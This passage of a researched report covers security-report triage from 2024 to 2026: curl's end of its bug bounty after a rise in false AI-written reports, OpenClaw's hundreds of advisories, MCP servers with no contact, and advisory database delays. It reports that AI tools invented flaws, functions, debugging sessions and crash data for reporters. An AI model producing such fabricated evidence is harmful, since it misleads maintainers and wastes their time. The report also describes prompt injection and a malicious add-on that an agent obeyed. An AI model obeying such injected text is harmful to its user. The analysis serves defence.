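The reports go to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, so they don't automatically become public. The company must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to reduce the risk. Guan's demonstrations alone would not have triggered this duty, because the Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. An installed coding agent fits the Act's definition of a product more clearly than a chatbot that people use only through a website.

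The Act's broader duties begin on 11 December 2027. Companies will need a contact address for reports and a policy on coordinated disclosure. In Piao and colleagues' study, 36% of companies had no such policy. Once a security update is available, companies will also have to publish information about the flaw it fixes, though they can delay if publishing would create a greater security risk. For products within the Act's scope, this should make it harder to fix a flaw without telling users.

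Volunteers who publish free software outside any commercial activity don't have these duties. The Act sets lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that provide lasting support for software meant for commercial use. A steward must report exploited flaws to the extent that it is involved in developing the software, but it can't be fined for breaking the rules. From December 2027, a company that finds a flaw in an open-source component of its product must report it to the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written. This could increase the number of reports that volunteers receive, but some of those reports should include a fix.

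## False AI-written reports and the end of curl's bounty, 2024 to February 2026

The fullest record of security reports overwhelming a small team comes from the data-transfer tool curl. Its maintainers publish many of the reports they reject, and Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, has written about its reports for years. curl isn't agent software, but its maintainers triage reports in much the same way as the maintainers of agent frameworks.

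In *The pressure*, Stenberg estimates that curl has perhaps 30 billion installations, in devices ranging from phones to kitchen equipment. Its security team had seven members in 2025, and only Stenberg worked on curl full time. Nearly all the published figures come from him. His team also decides which reports describe real vulnerabilities, and reporters sometimes disagree.

### More reports, fewer real flaws

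curl began its bounty with HackerOne in April 2019. By late 2024, a reporter could earn roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one, according to Stenberg, in *curl bug-bounty stats*. huntr's finders had earned about $55 on average. The table gives Stenberg's running totals since 2019, with confirmed rates calculated from them.

| Date of count | Reports | Confirmed flaws | Confirmed rate | Total paid |
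|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 415 | 64 | 15.4% | Over $70,000 |
| About October 2024 | 477 | 73 | 15.3% | $84,260 |
| About April 2025 | 520 | 78 | 15.0% | Not given |
| July 2025 | Not given | 81 | Not given | Over $90,000 |
| January 2026 | Not given | 87 | Not given | Over $100,000 |

The Stack found only $16,300 in payments on curl's HackerOne profile. The profile probably leaves out money from the Internet Bug Bounty, which had also paid for flaws in Python. curl had paid almost $17,000 from its own funds before that programme took over the payments.

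The confirmed rate in the table barely changes because it averages over every year since 2019, but the yearly counts show a much sharper change. curl received 86 reports in 2024 and 181 in 2025, according to the 2 January 2026 issue of *Daniel's week*, Stenberg's newsletter. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg puts the confirmed rate above 15% in earlier years and below 5% from the start of 2025. These figures imply about 13 real flaws in 2024 and at most nine in 2025, while other reports rose from about 73 to at least 172.

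Of the 477 reports in the late-2024 count, 92 were still useful because they described ordinary bugs that curl's developers would want to fix. The 2025 rate may leave out some good reports, because Stenberg mentioned in his newsletter of 20 December 2025 that several had arrived by email. The team received 12 reports through HackerOne that week and confirmed none of them.

Nobody knows how many of the reports came from AI. By about April 2025, the team had labelled only 11 of the 520 reports "AI slop", its term for careless AI-written reports, according to a post by Stenberg (as bagder). In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg put the share at about 20% of that year's reports. In his slides for *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (2026), he gave a range of 30 to 70% and said the exact rate is hard to assess. As of July 2025, about three-quarters of that year's reports were neither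 obvious slop nor real vulnerabilities, and Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many of those reporters too.

### What a false report looked like

On the morning of 28 December 2023, someone reported a buffer overflow in curl's code for WebSocket connections. A buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, may let an attacker take control. The report was in good English and proposed a fix, and the reporter had a decent reputation on HackerOne. Stenberg spent 19 minutes reading the code three times, couldn't find the flaw and asked where it was. The replies, which he thought a language model had probably written, contained more invented details, and he closed the report that afternoon.

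Some reports also included false evidence. Stenberg's slides describe one that named a function curl doesn't have. It also contained the output of a debugging session that never took place and the memory details of a crash that didn't happen. More than half of the 21 false reports he listed in July 2025 claimed a buffer overflow or another memory error. These claims sound plausible because curl is written in C, which leaves programmers to manage memory themselves.

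The writing style of some reports showed that they were AI-written. Stenberg's warning signs include excessive politeness, perfect English and great length. But people also use AI to translate genuine findings, so the team couldn't reject a report just because a model had worded it. By 27 December 2025, he wrote in his newsletter, reporters almost always used AI. One had sent a 736-line report that could have been 20 lines long.

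Earlier bad reports were often raw scanner results, which the team could usually dismiss within minutes. The team can't dismiss a more detailed report just because a test fails to reproduce the flaw, since the flaw might appear only with another version, setting or operating system. Someone who knows the code has to work out whether the attack is possible at all.

In July 2025, Stenberg estimated that each report took three or four team members between 30 minutes and three hours apiece. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. At that rate, the eight reports that arrived in one week that month would have taken 12 to 96 hours. Some team members had only about three hours a week for curl.

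Reporters used to put in similar effort. In *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*, Stenberg told Holterhoff that anyone who sent a substantial report two years earlier had spent time thinking and testing first. AI removed most of that work for reporters but not for maintainers.

### Could a model reject the bad reports?

If AI can easily write false reports, a project might hope to use AI to reject them. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Reviewers' Lens*, using 9,942 public HackerOne reports, including 180 about curl. Reviewers had accepted 8,542 and rejected 1,400. The researchers gave each report's text to GPT-5, then a leading OpenAI model, and asked whether the report was valid.

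On a test set of 1,989 reports, GPT-5 was right 82% of the time, while calling every report valid would have been right 86% of the time. GPT-5 correctly identified 91% of the valid reports but only 27.5% of the invalid ones. RoBERTa, a smaller and older model that the researchers trained on past decisions, reached 88% accuracy but correctly identified only 42.5% of the invalid reports.

Zheng and colleagues studied why reviewers rejected reports of information disclosure, the most common type of flaw in the collection. Some reports described intended behaviour or a risk too small to act on. Others concerned files that were already public or products outside the programme's scope. curl's team had seen many reports like these, including claims that its website exposed information already in a public code repository.

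The researchers next gave GPT-5 up to three similar past reports, with the reasons for any rejections. The share of invalid information-disclosure reports it caught rose from 29% to 86%, and it still recognised 89% of the valid ones. Adding programmes' official lists of covered products made the results worse, perhaps because the lists were too general.

At those rates, a queue of 200 reports with 10 real flaws would shrink to about 36 reports, nine of them real. This would save much work, but the project would miss one real flaw unless someone checked the rejected reports. The result might not hold for curl. Reviewers had rejected only 14% of the reports in the study, a far smaller share than in curl's queue, and the researchers didn't test AI-written reports separately. An invented crash may also easily fool a model that judges only the text, whereas running the reporter's demonstration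 would expose it.

The study also found signs that reviewers favour reporters with high reputations. In 259 pairs of similar reports with different outcomes, the reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome 60% of the time and the worse one 25%. In the remaining pairs, the two reporters had equal reputations. But the researchers matched reports by how similar their text was, and their main example compares a company's programme with an open-source project's, and the two may have had different rules. Experienced reporters may also have supplied better evidence in videos or attachments, which the researchers didn't analyse.

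### From warnings to the end of payments

In January 2024, Stenberg wrote on his blog that convincing but false AI reports were taking developers away from useful work, and that he expected more of them.

In May 2025, curl began requiring reporters on HackerOne to say whether they had used AI. It also began banning anyone who sent what the team considered slop. Willison (2025) reproduced the announcement, in which Stenberg said curl had not yet received a valid security report made with AI's help. Stenberg discussed the bans and curl's new guidelines on using AI in Open Source Security's *Curl vs AI* (2025).

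The disclosure rule depended on reporters being honest, and reporters could get around a ban or a lower reputation score by opening a new account. Stenberg also publicly mocked some of the worst reports. One person told him this had ruined their professional life, and he acknowledged in his newsletter of 16 January 2026 that such a reporter might be a teenager who had made one mistake.

In July 2025, the curl team discussed ending the bounty but decided to wait. By August, Stenberg planned for curl to leave HackerOne, then stop paying bounties if that didn't help enough, and finally consider requiring a contract or deposit. He suspected that ending payments wouldn't change much.

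Monnerat (2025), in *Re: A future off HackerOne?*, suggested that curl accept reports only from people with a positive reputation. Stenberg liked the idea but replied that HackerOne had no such setting. HackerOne does have a minimum-signal rule, and its Node.js programme has blocked newcomers without a score, according to Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*. Stenberg may not have known about the rule, or it may not have met curl's needs.

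In January 2026, curl decided to leave HackerOne and end its bug bounty at the same time. Accounts of the date differ because the change took more than two weeks. On 14 January, Stenberg proposed removing the bounty from curl's documentation, and news outlets reported the plan before he announced it on 26 January. The bounty officially ended on 31 January, but his later posts give the date as 1 February, the first day without it.

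curl didn't introduce a fee or deposit. Stenberg thought international payments and refunds would create more work, and that a charge would deter some people with real findings.

The project moved its reports to GitHub's private reporting form, which didn't work well for the team. GitHub emailed the full text of each report, so details of an unfixed flaw could leak. The team couldn't publish rejected reports, label reports as slop or write comments that the reporter couldn't see. curl issues its own CVE numbers, but the form didn't let the team enter them. Stenberg announced in *curl security moves again* (25 February 2026) that curl would return to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

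### Did money cause the flood?

Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the reason for the false reports. Bounties had always attracted what he called "luck seekers", and AI let them produce a convincing report with almost no effort. The number of reports fell after the payments stopped.

But curl had offered bounties since 2019, and for years about 15% of reports were confirmed. The bounties alone can't explain why reports got so much worse in 2025. Cheap AI tools better explain the timing, though the money may have encouraged more people to use them on curl.

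HackerOne's comparison with other open-source programmes also weakens the argument that bounties caused the flood of reports. Over four quarters, reports to curl rose sharply, while reports to Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid bounties, stayed mostly flat or fell slightly. If bounties and cheap AI were enough to cause a flood, those programmes should have had one too. Stenberg didn't know why curl was worse affected. Differences in fame, reward size or the kind of code may have mattered, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

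Reporters also chose curl for the credit. Stenberg told Holterhoff that people want a curl CVE on their CV, so removing the money might make little difference. In February 2026, after the bounty had ended, a reporter appealed to MITRE because curl had refused to issue a CVE number for a bug it had already fixed. Many people also sincerely believed the AI had found a real flaw. The WebSocket report concerned experimental code that the bounty didn't cover, so the reporter couldn't have earned anything, though they may not have known that.

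Oyama and colleagues cite an estimate, based on more than 3,800 programme-months on HackerOne, that the number of reports depends only weakly on bounty size. This suggests that many people who report flaws have motives other than money. But removing a bounty may affect reporting differently from changing its size, especially among people who rely on AI and have little skill of their own.

Ending payments also risked driving away the reporters curl most needed. By late 2024, 27 people had earned all 69 of its bounties, and one of them, Harry Sintonen, had earned 25. Losing a few skilled reporters could have mattered more than losing hundreds of careless ones. Oyama and colleagues model a similar trade-off, in which rules that make reporting harder reduce triage costs but also drive away skilled reporters and leave attackers unaffected. In their model, a company with a fixed bounty benefits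 from such rules only if its triage burden is high enough. But the model ties the number of reports to the effort of skilled reporters, so it doesn't represent a flood of false reports from people with little skill.

### Better tools arrived at the same time

In his newsletter of 12 February 2026, Stenberg wrote that reports had fallen since the bounty ended, but that slop had already appeared on GitHub. Someone had also reported a real flaw, more than two decades old, without being offered any money. The move to GitHub could explain part of the fall, because careless reporters may not yet have found the new form.

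The return to HackerOne in March helps separate these explanations, because curl restored the old platform but not the payments. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and the share confirmed was back to 15 or 16%. People are therefore willing to send curl large numbers of reports without being paid. Stenberg, under the name bagder, replied "we changed nothing, the tooling changed" when asked what had improved the reports' quality.

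AI tools had begun to improve while curl was still paying bounties. In 2025, its developers fixed several hundred bugs that specialised AI code analysers had found (Stenberg, 2025, *A curl 2025 review*). As of 13 December, curl was waiting to publish three vulnerabilities, all found by people using AI tools. Good and bad AI reports therefore arrived during the same months, and one important difference was whether someone had checked the findings.

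Other projects saw a similar improvement. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined 120,918 public bug reports from 101 open-source projects. Among reports that involved AI and had received a clear verdict, the share that maintainers confirmed rose by about 4.9 percentage points per quarter between January 2024 and September 2026. Most were ordinary bug reports, and the share without a clear verdict also grew, from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2026. Still, curl's reports would probably have improved somewhat even if it had kept its bounty. HackerOne could estimate the effect of ending payments by comparing curl with similar programmes that kept paying over the same months.

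## Hundreds of advisories for OpenClaw, and tool servers with no one to contact, 2026

curl kept receiving reports after it stopped paying for them. OpenClaw, an AI assistant that runs on its user's own devices and takes instructions through messaging apps, has never paid for reports and has received far more. Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025, and it took its current name on 29 January 2026. By 26 August it had about 388,000 stars on GitHub, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026).

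OpenClaw can run commands, read files, control a web browser and use stored passwords. A missing permission check can therefore let an attacker do much of what the user can do on the same computer.

In a post on OpenClaw's website, Steinberger counts 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April, or about 83 a week. The maintainers published 535 of them as advisories and closed 746, which leaves 28 undecided. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) estimates that a popular open-source project gets two or three reports a week, so OpenClaw received roughly 30 times that number. At the article's range of two to eight hours per report, 83 reports would take 166 to 664 hours a week.

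### Three waves of advisories

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts 470 advisories into three waves. A later paper, *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), collects all 602 advisories that OpenClaw had published by 15 May. The last row of the table is the difference between the two totals.

| Period in 2026 | Advisories | Average per day |
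|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 16 February | 73 | 4.3 |
| 17 to 28 February | 150 | 12.5 |
| 1 March to 15 April | 247 | 5.4 |
| 16 April to 15 May | 132 | 4.4 |

The second wave began while the maintainers were still merging patches from the first, at about the time Steinberger joined OpenAI. His move brought the project more publicity, which may have attracted new people to report flaws. But the dates in the table are when the maintainers published the advisories, and some of the flaws may have been reported weeks earlier.

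The reporters in the first wave were more varied than Suwansathit and colleagues suggest when they describe it as a coordinated audit. Fort, in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, writes that his company's AI system found 15 of the first 73 flaws, more than any other reporter. At least five others must therefore have found the remaining 58. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) credits researchers at DepthFirst with finding an early flaw in late January. A GCVE record shows that Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative handled another, and many advisories credit pseudonymous individuals.

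### What reporters gained without a bounty

OpenClaw's *Security Policy* (2026) calls the project "a labor of love" with no budget to pay for reports. Reporters can still get public credit, and Steinberger describes every CVE against OpenClaw as a career trophy. Security companies can also use their findings as advertising. When AISLE announced the 15 flaws it had found, it called itself the leading source of OpenClaw disclosures.

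Some people wanted a role in the project. Vincent Koc, now chief architect at the OpenClaw Foundation, told GitHub that he turned to security work to get Steinberger's attention after Steinberger had ignored him. The project gained a skilled maintainer this way, but other people tried to fake a record like his. OpenClaw displayed badges showing how many of a person's code changes it had accepted, and maintainers treated the badges as a sign of trust. People began copying other contributors' proposed changes to earn them.

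OpenClaw published about 41% of the reports it received, while curl confirmed fewer than 5% in 2025. At four hours per report, OpenClaw's maintainers would spend about 10 hours on triage for each published flaw, compared with at least 80 at curl's rate. The lack of a bounty is only one possible reason for the difference. OpenClaw's code was new and changing quickly, so it probably had more easy-to-find flaws, and reporters' AI tools had improved since 2025.

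The share of reporters who had found a real bug may be higher than 41%. Steinberger describes all 746 closed reports as invalid, but OpenClaw's *Security Triage* instructions allow maintainers to close a report if it duplicates an earlier one, is wrong about the released software, falls outside the security policy, or describes a flaw the team fixed before releasing any version that contained it. Duplicates and reports of flaws fixed before release can still describe real bugs. The published figures don't show how many reports were closed for each reason.

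### Critical reports were usually wrong

Of the 109 reports listed as critical, the maintainers published 14 and closed 95, or 87%. They closed 54% of the other 1,200. Typical mistakes included reporting it as a flaw that an agent can run commands, that plugins can execute code, that a setting labelled dangerous is unsafe, or that someone who already has the owner's access token can do a lot of damage.

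Exaggeration, which was also common on huntr, probably explains much of the gap. How maintainers handle severity scores may explain some of it too. A valid report leaves the critical group if a maintainer lowers its score to high before publishing it. False reports are more likely to stay in the group, because nobody has much reason to correct the score on a report that is about to be closed.

OpenClaw's published advisories were less severe overall than the AI flaws in the huntr study. Of the 446 that Zhang and colleagues analysed, 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low. That makes 33% high or critical, compared with about 72% in the huntr study. This comparison can't show that OpenClaw's code was safer, because the project didn't pay more for serious flaws and published many minor ones.

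Of the 470 advisories in Suwansathit and colleagues' collection, the largest group, 121, concerned the gateway, which passes messages between the agent, its tools and the messaging apps. Seven of these were rated critical and 47 high. Another 119 concerned the connections to messaging apps, and 77 concerned the rules that decide which commands the agent may run. Only 11 concerned the text the model reads, where prompt injection takes place.

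Each flaw gets its own severity score, which can hide the danger of several used together. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three flaws, each rated moderate or high, that an attacker could combine to get from one of the agent's tool calls to running code on the user's computer. A maintainer who fixes the highest-scoring flaws first could leave part of such a chain in place for too long.

### How OpenClaw changed its reporting rules

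On 8 February 2026, OpenClaw asked reporters only for steps to reproduce the flaw, an impact assessment and, if possible, a small demonstration. By release 2026.2.12, it required eight items, including the affected component, the reporter's test environment and advice on a fix. It attributed the change to the volume of AI-generated scanner findings. Reports without a reproduction, a demonstrated impact and a proposed fix would go to the back of the queue.

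In a checklist dated 26 February, OpenClaw (2026) told reporters to confirm that the attack still worked on the latest version, give the exact file, function and lines, and show that the attack crossed a documented trust boundary, meaning a point where the software is supposed to stop one party from using another's access. OpenClaw later added similar requirements to the policy itself, along with a list of common false reports and a rule on duplicates. Under that rule, maintainers may keep the earliest high-quality report of a flaw and close the others, which gives a careful reporter some protection against someone who files a vague version first.

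The trust boundaries are based on the assumption that each installation serves one trusted person, or a group whose members trust each other. OpenClaw's maintainers consider it expected behaviour if one person sharing an installation can read another's chats. They advise people who don't trust each other to use separate installations, ideally on separate machines.

Like LlamaIndex's exclusions, this written rule speeds up triage, but it also leaves some real security problems without an advisory. OpenClaw's documentation warns that if everyone in a company's Slack workspace can message an agent, any of them can get it to use its tools and may be able to extract sensitive files. A company that misses this warning will not receive an advisory about the problem.

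An earlier version of OpenClaw's policy excluded all prompt injection attacks, while the later one excludes only those that don't bypass a control such as a login check, a tool restriction or a sandbox. OpenClaw's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) describes a flaw that qualifies under the later version. The model could change settings meant to be under the owner's control, and the maintainers rated the flaw high severity because they assume that hostile text can manipulate the model. Under the earlier version, they might have rejected a report that demonstrated the flaw with injected text.

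Disagreements over the assumed setup continued outside the reporting process. In the February paper *Agents of Chaos*, 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents over two weeks and found serious failures. Steinberger objects that they disabled safeguards, allowed broad access to system commands and used no sandbox, then presented the results as if ordinary users had the same setup. But according to OpenClaw's documentation, the intended default for a single trusted user is to run commands on the user's computer without approval prompts, and Steinberger tells companies to turn sandboxing on. If the defaults were similar in February, part of the tested setup was closer to normal use than his objection suggests.

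Written rules help only when reporters and their tools read them. *Not a security issue* (2026) describes a collection of around 500 code repositories that have some kind of threat model file, which sets out the attacks a project tries to prevent. The files had many names and some were several folders deep, so a scanning tool could easily miss them. A standard format for listing what is in and out of scope has existed for a couple of years, but the author had not seen a scanner that uses it.

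GitHub's reporting system also limited how many people could share the work. MEXC's *OpenClaw founder rips into ‘mess’ of GitHub’s security vulnerability reporting* describes Steinberger's complaint in March that only administrators could see the reports. A project that wanted more help with triage had to give more people extensive control over its code. He also complained that GitHub's API was too limited for agents to read and comment on reports on their own.

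Steinberger writes that the number of incoming reports has fallen significantly, and he credits improvements to the software. The stricter reporting rules arrived during the same months and may have discouraged some people from reporting. Publishing weekly report counts, with the reason each report was closed, would help separate the two explanations.

### How quickly did fixes arrive?

Some advisories show only a short gap between the last vulnerable release and the fix. OpenClaw's *GHSA-3x3x-h76w-hp98* (2026) concerns a way to write files that a command restriction should have blocked. The last vulnerable version was 2026.2.17, and the fix came in 2026.2.19. OpenClaw numbers its releases by date, so the two were two days apart. The advisory doesn't show when its two reporters contacted the project, so the response time can't be worked out from these dates.

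Other flaws lasted longer. NixOS, which tracks flaws in the packages it distributes, lists one in which OpenClaw treated membership of a WhatsApp group as permission for more powerful actions. It affected versions from 2026.3.22 until the fix in 2026.6.6. If the version numbers match the release dates, the exposure window was 76 days. OpenClaw released new versions often throughout that period, so frequent releases alone don't keep exposure windows short.

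The maintainers tried to release a fixed version before they published an advisory. In OpenClaw's *GHSA-37gc-85xm-2ww6* (2026), they entered the next planned release as the fixed version and left a note to publish the advisory once users could download that release. The triage instructions also say that maintainers must not close a report just because they have corrected the code under development, if the latest released version is still vulnerable. The corrected code can therefore be public before the advisory is. Version 2026.4.23 fixed the flaw that let the model change protected settings, and the advisory appeared on 5 May, 12 days after the date in the version number.

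Zhang and colleagues recorded each advisory's publication date, severity and code changes, but not the date of the original report. Their data therefore can't be used to calculate a typical response time to compare with the 11-day median that Shen and colleagues found for agent applications. The advisories described here are too few to establish a typical time either.

Working quickly caused problems for users. Steinberger writes that the team tightened restrictions and accepted that some features would stop working for people who ran OpenClaw safely on a single machine. Most of these changes protected against other users of a shared installation, a threat most people never face. Maintainers also told GitHub that users complained about limits on which folders the agent could reach.

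### Why an audit left out 130 advisories

Zhang and colleagues wanted to test whether code-scanning tools could find OpenClaw's known flaws. For each advisory, they needed the code from just before the fix. GitHub's advisory interface doesn't link to the code change that fixed a flaw, so they looked up each advisory in OSV, which often does. They treated the version immediately before that change as the vulnerable one.

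The researchers couldn't recover the code change for 130 of the 602 advisories (22%). They dropped another 26 because their tools couldn't scan the language of the affected files, which left 446. The 130 flaws may still have been fixed. A maintainer may have released a fix without linking it, or OSV may not have had the information when the researchers looked, perhaps because of the delays in reviewing advisories.

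The omissions make the 446 a less reliable picture of OpenClaw's flaws. Steinberger counted 14 published critical advisories by 30 April, but the researchers' collection, which runs two weeks past that date, has only 12. Unless the maintainers changed some severity scores, it is missing at least two critical advisories. Missing links also make it harder for users to check a fix or apply it to an older version.

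### What an advisory count measures

Two other projects also have many advisories. PraisonAI, the agent framework mentioned earlier, reportedly has about 120, and Open WebUI, a web interface that lets people share access to language models, reportedly has 78. Both totals are secondhand and may differ from GitHub's own listings. Even exact totals would be a poor way to rank the security of the three projects.

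Attention affects how many flaws people find. OpenClaw's fame made a CVE in it more valuable to a reporter, and its code is public, so anyone can scan it. Zhang and colleagues wrote scanning rules based on older OpenClaw advisories and ran them on the code as it stood on 5 June. Two tools produced 3,473 and 3,756 warnings. The researchers checked 50, and only six matched the kind of flaw the rule was meant to detect. They promise to report any new flaws privately before publishing them, but their disclosure statement doesn't give the maintainers' verdict on the six. Sending such warnings unchecked would mostly create work for maintainers, though a reporter who checked them all might add to the advisory count.

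The number of advisories also depends on how a project organizes its code. OpenClaw users can list the people allowed to give their agent instructions. Several of its connections to messaging apps matched people by display name or username, which anyone can change, instead of by a permanent account number. A stranger could take an approved person's name and command the agent. This mistake produced 13 advisories because OpenClaw had separate code for each app. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared identity check would have prevented all 13. If that shared check had contained the same mistake, OpenClaw might have published only one advisory, even though the flaw would have exposed just as many people.

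Before the fix for Telegram, one of OpenClaw's automated tests checked that approved usernames worked. The maintainers reversed the test to check that they no longer worked, and wrote a tool to convert users' existing lists to account numbers. The code had worked as its developers intended, but they saw it as a vulnerability once they considered who could change a username.

Incomplete fixes like those in PraisonAI can also raise the count. A reporter who finds a route that the first patch missed may get a new advisory, even though a thorough fix would have closed both routes. The second advisory doesn't mean that the project has twice as many dangerous features.

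Projects also differ in their rules on scope. Open WebUI has separate accounts, so one user reading another's private chats would normally count as a flaw. OpenClaw excludes similar reports about people who share an installation. If both projects received identical reports of this kind, Open WebUI would publish more advisories.

Maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory. Socket, which sells tools for checking open-source packages, counted 255 OpenClaw advisories earlier in the surge and noted how easily maintainers can publish one on GitHub. A project that fixed the same 255 flaws without publishing advisories would appear to have a perfect record, but its users would be worse off because they wouldn't know which versions to replace.

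Raw totals can include the same flaw twice. GitLab's *GHSA-8mr2-f9wf-hcfq* (2026) shows an OpenClaw advisory from 21 March that the database later withdrew as a duplicate. The withdrawn page stays online to preserve existing links, so anyone who counts pages without reading them will include it.

Many security problems never become advisories. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) draws on 358 public GitHub issues that carried a security label in OpenClaw's repository. The researchers kept 180 that described concrete concerns, of which 43 were still open. Some may overlap with published advisories, and the closed issues were not necessarily fixed. The researchers treated the issues as reports of possible weaknesses and did not confirm that attackers could exploit them.

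Malicious add-ons are easy to miss for the same reason. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a finance add-on for OpenClaw, reported through a public issue, whose instructions told users to install a harmful program. The agent treated the add-on's text as trustworthy and passed the instructions on to the user, so the attack didn't need a coding error in OpenClaw. Removing the add-on protects future users, but there is no new version of OpenClaw for an advisory to recommend.

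A high number of advisories shows that people examined the software, that someone read their reports and that the maintainers were willing to publish. To judge security, a user would also need to know how many serious flaws remain unfixed, how long fixes take and whether the affected features are in use.

### MCP servers with no one to contact

OpenClaw had far more help than most open-source projects. Tencent provided full-time maintainers, NVIDIA contributed engineering time, and OpenAI gave the project access to its models and a tool for finding flaws. Most of the maintainers still had day jobs, but anyone who reported a flaw could expect somebody to look at it. Many MCP servers, by contrast, are small programs by a single developer, who may have written the server as a weekend experiment and stopped checking messages about it.

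*Not a security issue* notes that a surprising share of even widely used repositories have no security policy. It recommends at least adding a contact address and turning on GitHub's private reporting form. Both take a few minutes, but a developer who has abandoned a server won't do either. Publicly asking for a contact may then alert attackers that the server has a flaw while its owner remains unaware.

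A July 2026 study tested 414 MCP servers and found 68 reportable flaws, so at most about 16% of the servers had one. Researchers who tried to notify the owners of MCP servers ran into missing contact details, and a report to a registry, a public directory of servers, went unanswered. Some of the flaws received CVE numbers, so a missing contact doesn't always keep a flaw out of the public record.

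The July study also found that 41.6% of the servers it confirmed were gone within three days. A reporter who spent those three days looking for a contact address would have found many of the servers already offline. The usual 90-day deadline makes sense only if the developer uses the time to write a fix and the product still exists when the deadline arrives.

When a server disappears, its owner hasn't necessarily fixed the flaw. The owner may have finished a test, moved the server to a new address or let a hosting account expire. If the same code is running elsewhere, other users may still be exposed. The reporter also can no longer use the original server to check whether a repair works. The servers that vanish quickly may differ from the ones people rely on, which may not disappear at the same rate.

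Advisories also work poorly for vanishing servers. A server that someone runs for others may have no version number, and its users can't install a fix themselves. They need the operator to fix it, or a warning to stop connecting their agents to it.

The operator may not have written the code either. If the flaw is in a published package, its developer can release a fix, but each operator still has to install it. If the flaw comes from an operator's unsafe setting, the developer may have nothing to fix. A reporter who sees only a network address can't always tell which of the two to contact.

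Registries could help because developers already go to them to list their servers. A registry could require a working security contact, pass reports to the owner and remove a listing if the owner doesn't respond to a serious report. Its staff would first have to check that the report was real, and this kind of moderation can be a lot of work. The team at ClawHub, OpenClaw's add-on marketplace, closed more than 700 moderation issues in a month, and around 460 were appeals from developers whose add-ons an automated check had wrongly flagged.

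## Delays in vulnerability numbers and public databases, 2024 to 2026

OpenClaw's maintainers published hundreds of advisories, but an advisory triggers an automatic warning only if a scanner can match it to the software someone has installed. A scanner such as Dependabot reads a project's list of packages and versions and looks each one up in a database of known flaws. If a flaw's entry is missing or incomplete, the scanner shows no alert, just as it would for a safe package.

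### How a fixed flaw can go unnoticed

Suppose the maintainer of an agent framework fixes a serious flaw in version 1.5. People using version 1.4 need to upgrade, but gaps in the public record can keep them from finding out.

| Missing from the record | Effect on someone using version 1.4 |
|---|---|
| CVE number | Tools that search by CVE number find nothing, and security teams can't easily tell whether two warnings concern the same flaw |
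| Reviewed GitHub advisory | Dependabot sends no alert, even if the maintainer's own advisory is public |
| Correct package name and versions | The flaw has a public record, but scanners can't connect it to the installed package |

The last gap is a wrong or missing package name in a security advisory, which may mean that affected users never get an alert. GitHub tells maintainers to use the package's name in the registry from which users download it. That name may differ from the project's name. A project that publishes the same code as a Python package and a JavaScript package needs an entry for each.

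### Two routes to a GitHub review

Of the 23,563 reviewed advisories that Segal and colleagues studied, about 67% came through the NVD and 26% came from a project's own advisory. The table shows the delays on each route after June 2022, when GitHub finished importing old NVD records.

| Delay | Project's own advisory | Through the NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Publication to review, median | 0.45 days | 0.84 days |
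| Publication to review, slowest 5% | Over 4.5 days | Over 146 days |
| Patch to review, median | 2 days | 28 days |
| Patch to review, slowest 10% | Over 79 days | Over 672 days |

A typical NVD record waited less than a day for review once it appeared in GitHub's database, so most of the 28 days probably passed before then, while the fix was public but GitHub had no record of the flaw. Hiring more reviewers at GitHub would do little to shorten that part of the delay. This estimate is rough because the researchers could find patch dates for only some advisories, so the two medians cover different sets.

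Projects that publish their own advisories also tend to be better organised. About 69% of them had a security policy, compared with 40% of the others. Better organisation may explain some of the difference in speed, in which case persuading a neglected project to publish its own advisories would help less than the table suggests.

Segal and colleagues represent the two routes with a queueing model. All advisories eventually join one line, and GitHub reviews them in order. Those that go through the NVD first spend a random amount of time there, without holding one another up. The average time from patch to review is:

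T = 1 / (μ₁ − λ) + p / μ₂

Here λ is the number of advisories that arrive each day, μ₁ is the number GitHub can review each day, *p* is the share that go through the NVD first, and 1/μ₂ is the average extra delay on that route. With the researchers' values, this gives:

1 / (3.433 − 3.413) + 0.474 / 0.006 = 50 + 79 = 129 days

If only 10% of advisories went through the NVD first, the average would fall to about 67 days. Reviewers in the model have almost no spare capacity, so a 0.3% rise in arrivals, to 3.423 a day, would double the 50-day wait for review. Above 3.433 a day, the backlog would keep growing.

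These figures are a poor basis for forecasts, because the researchers chose a review capacity that reproduced the average wait instead of measuring that capacity. A few very late reviews also pull the average up. In a queue of this kind with a 50-day average, the median wait would be about 35 days, but the measured median for projects' own advisories was two days.

The researchers also checked the model by measuring the gap between each advisory's place in the arrival order and its place in the review order. A statistical test found no difference between the gaps in the real and simulated data. But if they counted moves up the queue and moves down it with opposite signs, the gaps would average zero in any queue, so the model could not have failed the test.

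The study ended before the 2026 surge. In May of that year, GitHub published 1,560 reviewed advisories, more than five times its usual monthly number, and still fell behind. Reviews took about a week from mid-April, and later a meaningful share took several weeks. GitHub prioritizes severe flaws and projects whose flaws would have the most impact, so an advisory for a little-used MCP server may wait longer than most.

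### The NVD stops trying to analyse everything

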